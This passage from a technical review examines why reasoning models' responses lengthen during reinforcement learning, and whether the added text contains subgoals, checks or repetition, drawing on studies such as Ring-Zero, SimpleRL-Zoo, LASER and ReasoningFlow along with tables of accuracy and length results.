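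The penalty doesn't always stop responses from growing longer. *Ring-Zero* applied it to a trillion-parameter model throughout the first stage of training, with a small coefficient and a new reference model every 400 steps, and the responses still lengthened.

### Growth on problems the model already solves

Under standard GRPO, every response to a problem that the model always solves has zero advantage, so the problem can directly affect the update only through a penalty for drift from a reference model. *Anti-Length Shift* selected such problems at the start of a training run without this penalty and found that responses to them still grew longer. The same happened on test problems, so the model had not simply memorized longer solutions.

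The proposed explanation is that training on hard problems makes the model more likely to write words such as "wait" and "however", which tend to begin a new stretch of reasoning. Because the same model handles easy problems, it also becomes more likely to write these words there, where they aren't needed.

To test this, the paper counted "reasoning words" in responses to test problems. The counts rose with length on problems the model always solved and on those it solved less than 60% of the time, and rose more on the harder ones. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the list of about 50 words and phrases includes common ones such as "so", "if" and "let", whose counts rise with length anyway. A better test would be to train a copy of the model without the hard problems and check whether its responses to easy ones still grew.

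Supervised fine-tuning also lengthened responses to the easy problems. It computes no advantages and applies no penalty for wrong answers, so growth of this kind doesn't require reinforcement learning. But the effect of fine-tuning on length depends on the training examples. Average response length fell slightly during the fine-tuning of Phi-4-reasoning.

The paper's remedy, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, provides stronger evidence that habits spread between problems. It acts only on groups in which every response is correct. It truncates any response more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average, if this removes at least 32 tokens, and then checks the answer again. A response that loses its final answer is marked wrong. If this happens to one response in a group of 32, its advantage falls from zero to −5.57, and the other 31 get +0.18 each.

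The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with accuracy in percent and length in tokens. AMC is another high school mathematics competition.

| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 length | AMC accuracy | AMC length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 15,498 | 64.1 | 10,316 |
| Full method | 52.2 | 5,151 | 80.6 | 3,140 |
| Without truncation of outliers | 51.5 | 6,879 | 81.3 | 4,851 |
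| With equal weight for every token | 49.5 | 6,334 | 79.4 | 3,964 |

The truncation affected fewer than 0.5% of training responses, all on problems the model had just solved every time. Yet it reduced average length by 25% on AIME 2024, where the model still failed about half the time. A change that starts on easy problems can evidently spread to hard ones, which makes it more plausible that changes also spread from hard problems to easy ones. Most of the reduction from 15,498 tokens came from the rest of the training recipe, which included a cap of 8,000 tokens.

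This explains how growth spreads, but not what starts it. On the hard problems, the model may have learned useful checks, or the loss may have made it wordier, since the run divided each response's loss by its length. Either habit could then carry over to problems that gave the model no reason to write more.

### Length inertia in Ring-Zero

*Ring-Zero* found similar growth on solved problems. It calls this growth length inertia and describes it as a flaw in the training method. The project trained a trillion-parameter model from its base version without human-written reasoning, and compared training settings on a 104-billion-parameter version.

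The choice of questions may have exaggerated the effect. *Ring-Zero* describes them as simple questions that the model solved at the first attempt within a batch. If *Ring-Zero* made a new selection from each batch, later selections would have included harder questions that the model had since learned to solve, and these may need longer responses. *Anti-Length Shift* avoided this problem by choosing its questions at the start.

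*Ring-Zero* also compared response limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. With the higher limit, average responses were nearly twice as long, but the reward was only marginally higher. The paper concludes that the model uses whatever length it is allowed, on easy and hard problems alike. The small gain in reward is good evidence that much of the extra text was unnecessary. But the average doesn't show that all problems contributed equally, since it would also rise if the model kept writing only on problems it couldn't solve. Models don't always use the extra length, since in AceReason-Nemotron the average settled well below the limit each time the limit was raised.

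The paper attributes the growth to its token-level loss, which sums over all tokens without dividing by response length. It argues that the model learns to write more because longer responses receive more credit. But long wrong responses also receive a larger penalty, so this loss has no built-in preference for length. In the simple model with a constant chance of stopping, the effects of equally penalized responses of 400 and 1,600 tokens canceled exactly under this loss.

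Even so, the choice of loss had a large effect. Responses grew substantially with the token-level loss and stayed flat when the trainers divided each response's loss by its length. In the table above, equal weighting also made responses longer, and Liu and colleagues found faster growth when they canceled the division by length in GSPO. All three results conflict with the Dr. GRPO experiments, where removing the division reduced growth.

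One explanation is that longer responses were more often correct in these runs. Without division by length, the loss follows the expected reward, so it would then favor longer responses. Dividing by length would weaken this effect. Part of the growth would therefore be a response to real gains in accuracy, as DeepSeek proposed, at least on problems the model had not yet mastered. *Ring-Zero* doesn't report whether longer responses to the same question were more accurate, which would test this explanation. For the later stages of training, its developers fine-tuned the base model on shortened solutions and then divided the loss by response length to keep the growth from returning.

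The extra text clearly had no value in one comparison of two rules for the format reward. The looser rule required only that the model mark off its reasoning. The stricter one also required it to mark off its answer and then end the response immediately. Under the looser rule, length rose rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The developers read the responses and found that the model gave its answer and then kept writing garbled text. Such a response can still earn the full reward, and because it contains no end token, training reinforces the garbled text but never reinforces stopping. The runaway growth disappeared under the stricter rule.

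## Whether the added text contains subgoals, checks or repetition

The *Ring-Zero* developers found the garbled text by reading responses. In most training runs the added text makes sense, but there is too much of it for people to read, so researchers ask a second language model to label what it does. The labels usually include subgoal setting, so these studies are the most direct evidence on decomposition. They mostly find that longer responses contain more checks and changes of approach. Subgoals became clearly more common only in two very small models.

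### Subgoals and checks on Countdown

A Countdown puzzle with the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32 has the solution (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on such puzzles for 250 steps of PPO, with a cap of 1,024 tokens. Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. By the end, Qwen was about twice as accurate as Llama.

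GPT-4o-mini counted the four behaviours, using a separate question and examples for each. One example of verification was "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22". In Qwen, verification and backtracking rose along with accuracy. Llama showed little of any of the four throughout training.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama-3.2-3B did, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model over 20 times its size. The fine-tuning that let Llama catch up used 1,000 solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gandhi and colleagues prepared one set of solutions with backtracking alone, three that paired backtracking with one other behaviour, and one with all four. Qwen also improved substantially after this fine-tuning. Llama did equally well when every example solution had a wrong answer, so it must have learned a way of working on the puzzles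 rather than copied correct solutions.

Because those examples came from Countdown itself, the researchers also continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text selected and rewritten to contain the behaviours. After 8.3 million tokens of this text and the same reinforcement learning, Llama performed about as well as Qwen. A copy trained on the same amount of text with few of the behaviours improved only a little.

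When Llama had learned all four behaviours from examples, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent, but subgoal setting and backward chaining less frequent. Subgoal setting persisted through training when the examples had paired it only with backtracking. It probably declined in the first case because these puzzles need at most three operations, so a model that tries combinations and checks each one gains little from stating an intermediate target.

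This is good evidence that training can add reflection while reducing stated subgoals. It is weaker evidence about decomposition itself, because a model can break a problem down without stating the subgoals. Park and colleagues studied the structure of answers to the same puzzle and found that their models learned to split it in ways that had been left out of training. Gandhi and colleagues also expect the useful behaviours to differ from task to task, and subgoals may help more in a long proof than in a short puzzle.

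### Ten base models on mathematics

*SimpleRL-Zoo* extended this kind of analysis to competition mathematics. Its version of GRPO gave every token in a group the same weight, so division by response length can't explain why responses grew. During training, the researchers used GPT-4o to mark whether each of the models' solutions to OlympiadBench problems contained backtracking, verification, subgoal setting or enumeration (working through all the possible cases). They also tracked the average length of responses that ended on their own, which leaves out runaway text.

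The table shows how the share of responses with each behaviour changed in eight of the models, and gives their average accuracy, in percent, on the project's mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Subgoal setting | Checks and enumeration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Up 4–5 times | Noticeably up | 12.1 → 20.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Up 4–5 times | Noticeably up | 18.5 → 36.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Little change | Little change | 40.3 → 55.2 |
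| Qwen-2.5-32B | Little change | Little change | 45.9 → 61.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Little change | Up 3–4 times | 10.6 → 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Little change | Up 3–4 times | 11.3 → 29.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Little change | Verification and backtracking up from near 0% to about 50% | 27.6 → 49.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Low throughout | Low throughout | 5.3 → 18.6 |

The two smallest Qwen models are the best evidence that reinforcement learning can make stated subgoals more common. According to *SimpleRL-Zoo*, subgoal setting changed little in other models because they could already reason step by step. The small models were therefore catching up with what larger ones did before training. R1-Zero began from a base model hundreds of times larger, so this explanation probably doesn't apply to it.

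Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B gained about 15 points in accuracy with hardly any change in the four behaviours. Their responses grew slowly, and the behaviour labels didn't capture whatever the extra text contributed. Length curves can also be misleading. Mistral-7B-v0.1's average response grew too, but when the researchers read the responses, they found incoherent text in a mixture of languages, much of it cut off by the token limit.

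The increases in checking need a correction for length, because a longer response has more chances to contain at least one check. If a model has a 5% chance of starting a check in any stretch of 100 tokens, and training never changes this, a 300-token response will contain a check 14% of the time ($1-0.95^3$) and a 1,200-token response 46% of the time ($1-0.95^{12}$), or 3.2 times as often. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200 in 80 training steps, so its threefold to fourfold increase in checking is about what a constant rate per token would produce.

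Mistral-Small-24B is much better evidence of a change in how readily a model checks its work. If 2% of its responses initially contained a check, a tenfold increase in length alone would raise the share to only about 18%, well short of 50%.

The same measure can also miss real growth. A response with one check and a response with ten count equally, so the share stops rising once most responses contain a check. Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B often showed these behaviours from the start, so they could have begun checking their work several times per problem without raising the share much.

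### Reflection before reinforcement learning

*SimpleRL-Zoo* describes reflection in Mistral-Small-24B as emerging "from scratch", which would mean that training created the behaviour rather than making an existing one more frequent. For R1-Zero, the evidence suggests that training made existing reflection more frequent. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Nearly all of them already reflected on their work, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, though R1-Zero reflected more often. In a response about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows.

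The comparison of base models makes reflection look more common than it was in individual responses. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question and counted the question if any response contained reflection. If 5% of responses contained it, about 34% of questions would be counted ($1-0.95^8$).

Even a rare behaviour can spread, though, because training uses so many responses. R1-Zero's training used 512 at every step, so a behaviour found in one response in 1,000 would appear about every other step, and more than 5,000 times over the run. Training would make the behaviour more frequent if responses containing it were correct more often than others in their groups. A base model may therefore already have a behaviour even if its measured rate is near zero, as it was for Mistral-Small-24B.

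Reinforcement learning can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears in a response. Gandhi and colleagues argue that this is why Llama improved so little on its own. In their experiments, fine-tuning and further pretraining supplied the missing behaviours, and reinforcement learning then determined which became more frequent.

Base models are trained on millions of human solutions that break problems into parts, so the practice is unlikely to have originated in reinforcement learning. "Learned decomposition" could still mean that reinforcement learning teaches a model to do this more often, or on the problems where it helps, and either would be an improvement.

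### What disappears when responses are shortened

If decomposition required much of the text in long responses, shortening them should remove subgoals or make the answers worse. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, a separate team (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened the responses of models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an invalid format. Their method, LASER, adds 0.5 if a correct response stays within a target length. A correct response that exceeds the target still earns 1, whereas it would count as a failure under a strict token cap.

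A refined version, LASER-D, sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard problems and updates them during training. Each target is the shortest length at which at least one correct response should fit. With eight responses per problem, LASER-D assumes that at least six are correct for an easy problem, so the target needs to fit only one response in six. For a hard problem it assumes only one is correct, so the target must fit every response and stays near the limit of 16,384 tokens. Another version, LASER-DE, also adds 0.5 to the score of wrong responses that exceed the target, raising it from −0.5 to 0. This encourages the model to continue reasoning when it hasn't found the answer.

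The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with accuracy in percent and length in tokens. The averages cover AIME 2024, AMC 2023, OlympiadBench and 500 MATH problems.

| Version | AIME accuracy | AIME length | Average accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.9 | 15,956 | 56.9 | 10,177 |
| Trained with a cap of 8,192 | 24.8 | 4,465 | 55.3 | 2,915 |
| Trained with a cap of 4,096 | 19.2 | 2,481 | 49.4 | 1,646 |
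| LASER, target 8,192 | 31.5 | 6,589 | 60.2 | 4,509 |
| LASER-D, lowest target 4,096 | 34.2 | 5,750 | 60.3 | 3,520 |
| LASER-DE, lowest target 2,048 | 31.5 | 5,263 | 59.3 | 3,092 |
| LASER-DE, lowest target 4,096 | 35.0 | 5,789 | 59.5 | 3,577 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, LASER-D raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 58.3% while cutting response length from 13,414 tokens to 5,379. On the 32-billion-parameter model, LASER-DE cut length from 10,335 tokens to 6,785, and accuracy fell from 71.7% to 70.8%. Some of the gains in the smaller models probably came from extra training on mathematics problems rather than from shorter responses. The published comparison doesn't include a run with the same training but no pressure on length, so it can't separate the two effects.

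Liu and colleagues then examined how the mix of behaviours changed as responses got shorter. They used GPT-4.1-mini to label the behaviours in 480 responses to AIME problems at each stage of the LASER-DE run whose lowest target was 2,048 tokens. Backtracking fell from over 30% of all labelled behaviours to just above 10%. Verification and enumeration kept roughly the same share, and the share of subgoal setting rose slightly.

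These figures are shares of the labelled behaviours, not of responses, so they don't show that the model set as many subgoals as before. If one behaviour becomes rarer, the shares of the others rise even if they occur no more often.

| Measure | Before shortening | After shortening |
|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 16,000 | 5,300 |
| Backtracking, subgoals, other behaviours | 30, 20, 50 | 4, 9, 27 |
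| Subgoals per response | 20 | 9 |
| Subgoals as a share of behaviours | 20% | 22.5% |
| Subgoals per 1,000 tokens | 1.25 | 1.70 |

In this case, backtracking falls from 30% to 10% of behaviours, as in the real run, and the share of subgoals rises slightly. But subgoals per response fall by more than half, while subgoals per 1,000 tokens rise by 36%. The published result is consistent with this case and with one in which the number of subgoals held steady. It does show that backtracking fell faster than the other behaviours.

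The frequency of reflective words supports this. Liu and colleagues counted seven such words and phrases, including "wait" and "however", and divided the count by the number of tokens. This rate fell notably as responses got shorter, so the removed text must have used these words more often than the text that remained. Later in training, the rate rose again while responses stayed short.

In one example, the original model used 2,145 tokens to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It took a while to reach the distance formula and spelled out a simple addition piece by piece. After finding the answer, 3√13, it repeated the arithmetic, worked out the distance again with the Pythagorean theorem, and discussed whether subtracting the coordinates in the opposite order would matter. The LASER-D version followed the same steps to the answer in 550 tokens. It left out the wordy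 phrasing along the way and the repeated confirmation afterwards.

The experiment identifies text that a finished model can do without, which may differ from the text that reinforcement learning added. These models had learned to write long responses by imitating R1. Still, if the models had needed most of that length to split up problems, cutting it by nearly two-thirds should have made them less accurate.

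### Behaviours in newly solved problems

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, asked which behaviours appear when training enables a model to solve a problem. They took problems that a model had failed before reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, these were 87 problems from the mathematics benchmark Minerva and 37 from GPQA. They then used GPT-4o to mark which of six behaviours each of the trained model's correct responses to these problems contained.

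The most common behaviors were subgoal setting and summarization (reviewing finished subtasks and choosing the next step). Verification, backtracking, backward chaining and anticipation of errors were less common, and barely appeared in Qwen2.5-7B-Base's mathematics solutions. They were more noticeable in Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained extensively on demonstrations of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that planning contributes most to success and that spontaneous reflection contributes little.

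Their measure of contribution can't support that conclusion. It is simply the share of correct responses in which a behaviour appears:

$$\text{Contribution}(b)=\frac{\text{correct responses containing } b}{\text{all correct responses examined}}$$

Most solutions to multi-step problems state some intermediate goal, whether or not they succeed. If 90% of the correct responses and 90% of the failed ones set subgoals, subgoal setting would score 0.9 despite having no connection with success. Comparing the correct responses with failed ones, or with the base model's attempts at the same problems, would have addressed this. The analysis does show that the trained models could solve many new problems with little visible reflection, which counts against the view that reflection drives the improvement.

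The categories also differ between studies, so the same sentence can count as evidence of planning in one paper and of reflection in another. Zhang and colleagues class backtracking as self-reflection, but Wang and colleagues count phrases that signal it as planning.

### Errors in keyword counts and model judges

Keyword lists are easy to apply and consistent, but the results depend heavily on which words are included. DeepSeek's list for R1-Zero included "wait" and "but". *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu and colleagues) left out "wait" and "try again" because these often appeared without any real reflection, and kept 15 expressions that were more specific, such as "recheck" and "think again". Even then, the expressions varied by model family. The Qwen models often wrote "re-evaluate" and "verify again", which the DeepSeek models never did, and the Llama models tended to write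 "think again". A fixed list can therefore make one family look more reflective than another because of its vocabulary.

Even a careful word list counts some phrases that aren't checks and misses some checks. In one response, "check again" described a step in a search loop (if a value of $k$ fails, increase it and check again) rather than doubt about earlier work. *SimpleRL-Zoo* found that reflective words stayed rare in DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses throughout training, while an analysis with GPT-4o showed a marked rise in reasoning behaviours. When the researchers read the responses, they found checks that used none of the listed words, such as recalculating intermediate results before the final step.

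Model judges can recognize such checks, but they also find reflection where there is none. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a response searches for the largest multiple of both 3 and 4 below 500. It rejects 496 because 3 doesn't divide it, then tries 492. GPT-4o-mini labelled this as self-reflection, although it is an ordinary search. To reduce such errors, Liu and colleagues combined the judge's labels with the keyword search. This removes many false positives but misses reflection that uses none of the keywords.

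They also note that the judge is prone to error on long and complex responses. This is a serious problem for research on length, because false positives may become more common as responses grow, which would look like emerging reflection. The judge's instructions could make this worse. *SimpleRL-Zoo* told GPT-4o to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors", and the LASER study reused the prompt. The prompt does allow an empty list, but the judge will probably still count doubtful cases as beneficial behaviors. Neither problem can easily explain a change as large as the one in Mistral-Small-24B, but either could account for part of a smaller one.

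### Whether plans are carried out

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme that shows whether a model pursued the subgoals it stated, which a count of subgoals can't show. The scheme divides a response into steps, gives each step one of eight labels, such as planning, reasoning or restatement, and links related steps with 14 kinds of connection. A "decompose" link joins a broad plan to a more detailed one, and an "execute" link joins a plan to the step that carries it out. If a stated subgoal has no "execute" link, the model never pursued it.

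Four of the researchers tested the scheme on 31 responses, with two people labelling each one independently. Their agreement was 0.89 for steps and 0.92 for links, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They most often disagreed about whether a step counted as reasoning. For example, one person labelled a proposal to use the midpoint formula "reasoning" and another labelled it "planning". That sentence contained the words "we can use", which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign of planning, so even trained readers may disagree about some of the phrases the planning account relies on.

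Lee and colleagues then had Google's Gemini models label 1,260 responses from five models. The automatic labels were reliable for steps but less so for links. They scored 0.87 for steps and 0.65 for links against the human labels, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and false labels.

Reasoning models organized their responses in similar ways. Lee and colleagues measured how much two models differed in the proportions of each pattern of two linked steps, where 0 means the proportions are identical. Two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, differed by 0.083, while the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 differed by 0.010. Because the comparison uses proportions, longer responses alone wouldn't produce this result. Training for reasoning seems to change the kind of text a model writes as well as the amount.

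The labels also separate checks on intermediate steps, which occurred 19.1 times per response, from checks on final answers, which occurred 6.1 times. Simpler counts combine the two. When a check on an intermediate step led to an explicit correction, the new step was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the step it replaced. These checks and corrections are clearly different from the repetition in the distance problem. However, 79.6% of the reasoning models' wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because they belonged to an approach that the model later abandoned.

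Some apparent changes of approach are decomposition. A model may split a problem into cases, assume one, work through it and move on to the next. Lee and colleagues found 2,514 patterns of this kind. A keyword search could easily count "suppose instead that $x$ is negative" as backtracking, although the model is following a plan that covers every case.

A few studies have tracked subgoals and response length together during training. Gandhi and colleagues used Countdown, *SimpleRL-Zoo* used mathematics, and the LASER study examined training in which responses became shorter. None of them measured how many of the added or removed tokens went into stating subgoals and solving them. Researchers could measure this by labeling responses from successive stages of a training run, with labels that link each plan to the steps that carry it out. Lee and colleagues studied only finished models and suggest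 that future work study training.

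## Whether the added checking improves answers

A check improves a response only if it catches an error that would otherwise have reached the final answer. Labeling a passage "verification" doesn't show whether it caught such an error, so several studies have compared each answer stated in a response with the correct one. Most checks after the first answer only confirm it. Checks on intermediate steps come earlier and are harder to study, but they may matter more.

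### Text after the first correct answer

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, an early study of overthinking in reasoning models, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview for the sum of 2 and 3. The model reached 5 within 39 tokens, then wrote twelve more solutions, including one in binary and one in Roman numerals, for a total of 901 tokens.

Their main measure, outcome efficiency, is the share of a response that the model needed to reach its first correct answer:

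$$\text{efficiency of one response}=\begin{cases}F/T & \text{if it contains a correct answer}\\ 0 & \text{if it doesn't}\end{cases}$$

$T$ is the total number of tokens in the response, and $F$ is the number that lead up to its first correct answer. The efficiency for a whole test is the average over its problems. For the problem 2 plus 3, the efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%.

Because unsolved problems count as zero, a model gets a low efficiency score on a hard test even if it wastes no text. Dividing efficiency by accuracy roughly corrects for this. The last column of the table shows the result for QwQ-32B-Preview, based on published figures, and estimates how much of a successful response came before the first correct answer. The estimate may be somewhat too high, because a response can contain a correct answer and still end with a wrong one.

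| Test | Accuracy | Average tokens | Outcome efficiency | Share before first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV (elementary school) | 96.9% | 742 | 41.9% | 43% |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 94.8% | 773 | 50.7% | 53% |
| MATH500 (competitions) | 93.0% | 2,408 | 52.3% | 56% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 59.6% | 3,228 | 51.4% | 86% |
| AIME 2024 (competition) | 46.7% | 9,481 | 38.4% | 82% |

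More than half of the text came after the correct answer on the easiest problems, but most of it came before the correct answer on AIME and GPQA. The model also wrote more separate solutions for easy MATH problems than for hard ones, averaging 3.7 on the two lowest levels and 3.0 on the two highest. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) similarly found that the frequency of reflection didn't reliably track difficulty, though reflection often made up about a third or more of reasoning steps.

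Chen and colleagues also found that, on the three easier tests, the first solution was already correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer. Later solutions therefore supplied the first correct answer in fewer than 8% of them.

In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a similar measure, the ratio of the first correct step. They split each response into steps at its line breaks, then divided the position of the first step with the correct answer by the total number of steps. In one example, the model had the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452.

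More than half of each of three models' correct responses to MATH-500, the same set of 500 problems, continued past the first correct answer. One of the three, DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had received further reinforcement learning, did little better than the model it started from. However, a single closing line that repeats the answer is enough to bring the measured ratio below 1, so some of these responses may have wasted very little.

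Both measures rely on the correct answer, which the model doesn't have while it is writing. Checking a right answer doesn't improve it, but the model must make the same check to catch a wrong one, so text after the correct answer can be identified as wasted only in hindsight. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how often it turns wrong answers into right ones.

### How often later checks change an answer

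Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured this in eight reasoning models, including a later version of DeepSeek-R1. They collected 3,427 responses per model to problems from five mathematics benchmarks and had another language model find every candidate answer. Human reviewers checked 426 of these candidates and judged that 94% were correctly identified. Kang and colleagues called the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection.

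Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful checking is, because one response can contain many reflections. Suppose 100 responses each give three more answers after the first, making 300 reflections. The first answer is right in 70 responses. Reflection corrects five of the 30 wrong answers and makes two of the right ones wrong. Only 1.7% of reflections are corrections, but they fix a sixth of the wrong answers, and accuracy rises from 70% to 73%.

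Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, reached a more negative conclusion. They compared the first solution in a response with the later ones, using five models on AIME 2025 and a difficult subset of GPQA, and left out responses in which both were right. In all ten combinations of model and test, later solutions made a right answer wrong more often than they corrected a wrong one. For Qwen3-32B on AIME, they corrected a wrong first answer in 7.1% of the remaining cases and made a right one wrong in 13.0%. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on GPQA, the figures were 0.9% and 21.2%.

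This conflicts with the net gain Kang and colleagues found. Leaving out the cases that were right both times raises both percentages but can't change which is larger. The choice of models and tests doesn't easily explain the conflict either, since both studies included AIME 2025 and two of the same models. The researchers may have divided responses into solutions differently, or compared the first answer with different later ones.

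They do agree that later text seldom corrects a wrong first answer. Jiang and colleagues report a failure rate of 75.4% to 82.8%, but the total behind these percentages includes right first answers that later text made wrong. Among wrong first answers alone, their figures imply a failure rate of 92% to 99%.

In another experiment, they inserted text telling Qwen3-8B that it had made an error early in its response. When this warning came during the first solution, the model corrected the error 67.1% of the time. When it came during later solutions, the model made a superficial change but kept the faulty reasoning 64.2% of the time and refused to correct the error 31.1% of the time, which leaves under 5% for real corrections. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the later warnings also came further from the error, but it suggests that checking works better before the model has settled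 on an answer.

Studies that only count checks from the first answer onward miss those made before it, and Lee and colleagues found that models check intermediate steps about three times as often as final answers. If an earlier check leads to a correction that makes the first answer right, Kang and colleagues would credit the improvement to the first attempt, not to reflection.

### Training with less checking, and with more

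If later checks add little, a model should be able to learn to stop sooner without losing accuracy. Huang and colleagues go further and claim that reasoning models already "implicitly know" when to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides this ability. Their method, SAGE, generates several possible next steps at a time. It keeps the partial solutions with the highest average log-probability per token:

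$$\Phi=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log \pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $\pi$ is the model and $y_1,\dots,y_k$ are the tokens so far. The search ends when it has enough solutions that contain the end-of-reasoning marker.

The first test used a version that searches one token at a time, on 100 MATH-500 problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. Ordinary sampling gave 84% accuracy with an average of 3,419 tokens, while the search gave 92% with 2,609. Keeping the partial solutions whose latest token was most probable shortened responses further, to 2,129 tokens, but accuracy fell to 79%. Accepting the end marker only when it ranked in the top half of the candidates raised accuracy to 89%. Stopping early was therefore not enough on its own to improve accuracy, and the model's confidence in stopping carried useful information.

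But the search selects whole lines of reasoning as well as stopping points. It may have found more direct solutions, which would improve accuracy even if the model could not detect when it was done. The 10,000-token limit may also have cut off some ordinary responses before they reached an answer.

Huang and colleagues then used SAGE in training. In each group of eight responses, SAGE produced two and ordinary sampling produced six. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in percent, then average length in tokens. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the first two models on R1's output.

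| Model and test | Before | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 83.2 / 4,882 | 83.6 / 3,907 | 84.8 / 2,915 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 25.1 / 12,300 | 28.3 / 8,767 | 28.8 / 7,243 |
| 7 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 91.6 / 3,871 | 92.0 / 3,219 | 93.0 / 2,141 |
| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 51.9 / 11,305 | 52.5 / 8,424 | 55.3 / 6,422 |
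| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 94.4 / 5,640 | 93.6 / 4,470 | 95.0 / 3,015 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 73.2 / 15,920 | 72.8 / 10,573 | 73.5 / 8,975 |

With SAGE, responses became 40% to 47% shorter and overall accuracy rose slightly in all six rows, though Qwen3-8B fell from 67.3% to 66.6% on AIME 2025. After this training, far fewer correct responses to MATH-500 continued past the first correct answer, so at least part of the text removed was unneeded confirmation. Ordinary GRPO accounted for a good deal of the shortening.

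Training a model to drop every check may lower its accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview to prefer shorter versions of its own correct responses. One set of preferred responses stopped at the first correct solution, and another also kept the next correct one. On MATH500, the model trained on the first set scored 91.0% with an average of 1,016 tokens, and the model trained on the second scored 92.8% with 1,331, close to the original's 93.0%. This suggests that one further check is useful and most of the others aren't, although the two trained models differ by only nine problems out of 500. On AIME 2024, the model trained to keep one check used an average of 5,155 tokens, down from the original's 9,481, and its accuracy was 43.3% compared with 46.7%, a difference of one problem.

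Kang and colleagues tested the effect of adding reflection to the training examples. They took long correct solutions by other models and cut them off at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each version. Each training set had 28 million tokens, so the version with the most reflection covered about half as many problems as the one with the least.

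The models trained on the most reflection scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model learns several ways to approach the same problem from seeing repeated solutions. The models may also have learned to check intermediate steps before giving any answer. In either case, training on reflective text can improve a model even if the model rarely corrects its answers by reflecting on them.

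### Responses with and without reflection

DeepSeek's original claim concerned R1-Zero, and in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues tested whether that model's reflective responses were more accurate than its other responses. They gave it MATH questions eight times each and kept the questions that drew at least one reflective response. They then sampled 100 responses to each of these questions and compared the accuracy of responses with and without self-reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate.

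Comparing responses to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions. But the researchers didn't assign reflection at random, and a model may reflect mainly when a solution is going badly. For example, 50 of the 100 responses might go smoothly, contain no reflection and be right 90% of the time. The other 50 might run into trouble and, because they include reflection, be right 70% of the time instead of 40%. The reflective responses would then be 20 points less accurate than the rest, even though reflection had improved them.

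The result also depends on how one counts ties. If R1-Zero always solves a question, responses with and without reflection both score 100%, and the question counts as one where reflection brought no advantage. Small groups add noise, since one lucky answer changes a group's accuracy by 20 points if only five of the 100 responses contain reflection. The test is evidence against a large, consistent benefit from reflection, but it is compatible with a modest one.

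Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reflection might also help the model explore during training, which their test doesn't cover. For example, a second attempt might produce the only correct response in a group. GRPO would then reinforce the whole response, including the method that worked, and the model might later use that method on its first attempt. This would fit the gain in first answers that Kang and colleagues found, although they used supervised fine-tuning.

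### Why wrong answers tend to be longer

Critics of long reasoning often point out that wrong responses are longer than right ones. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and colleagues found this in all four models they measured. Each cell gives the average length in tokens of correct responses, then of incorrect ones. MMLU-STEM has multiple-choice questions in science and engineering.

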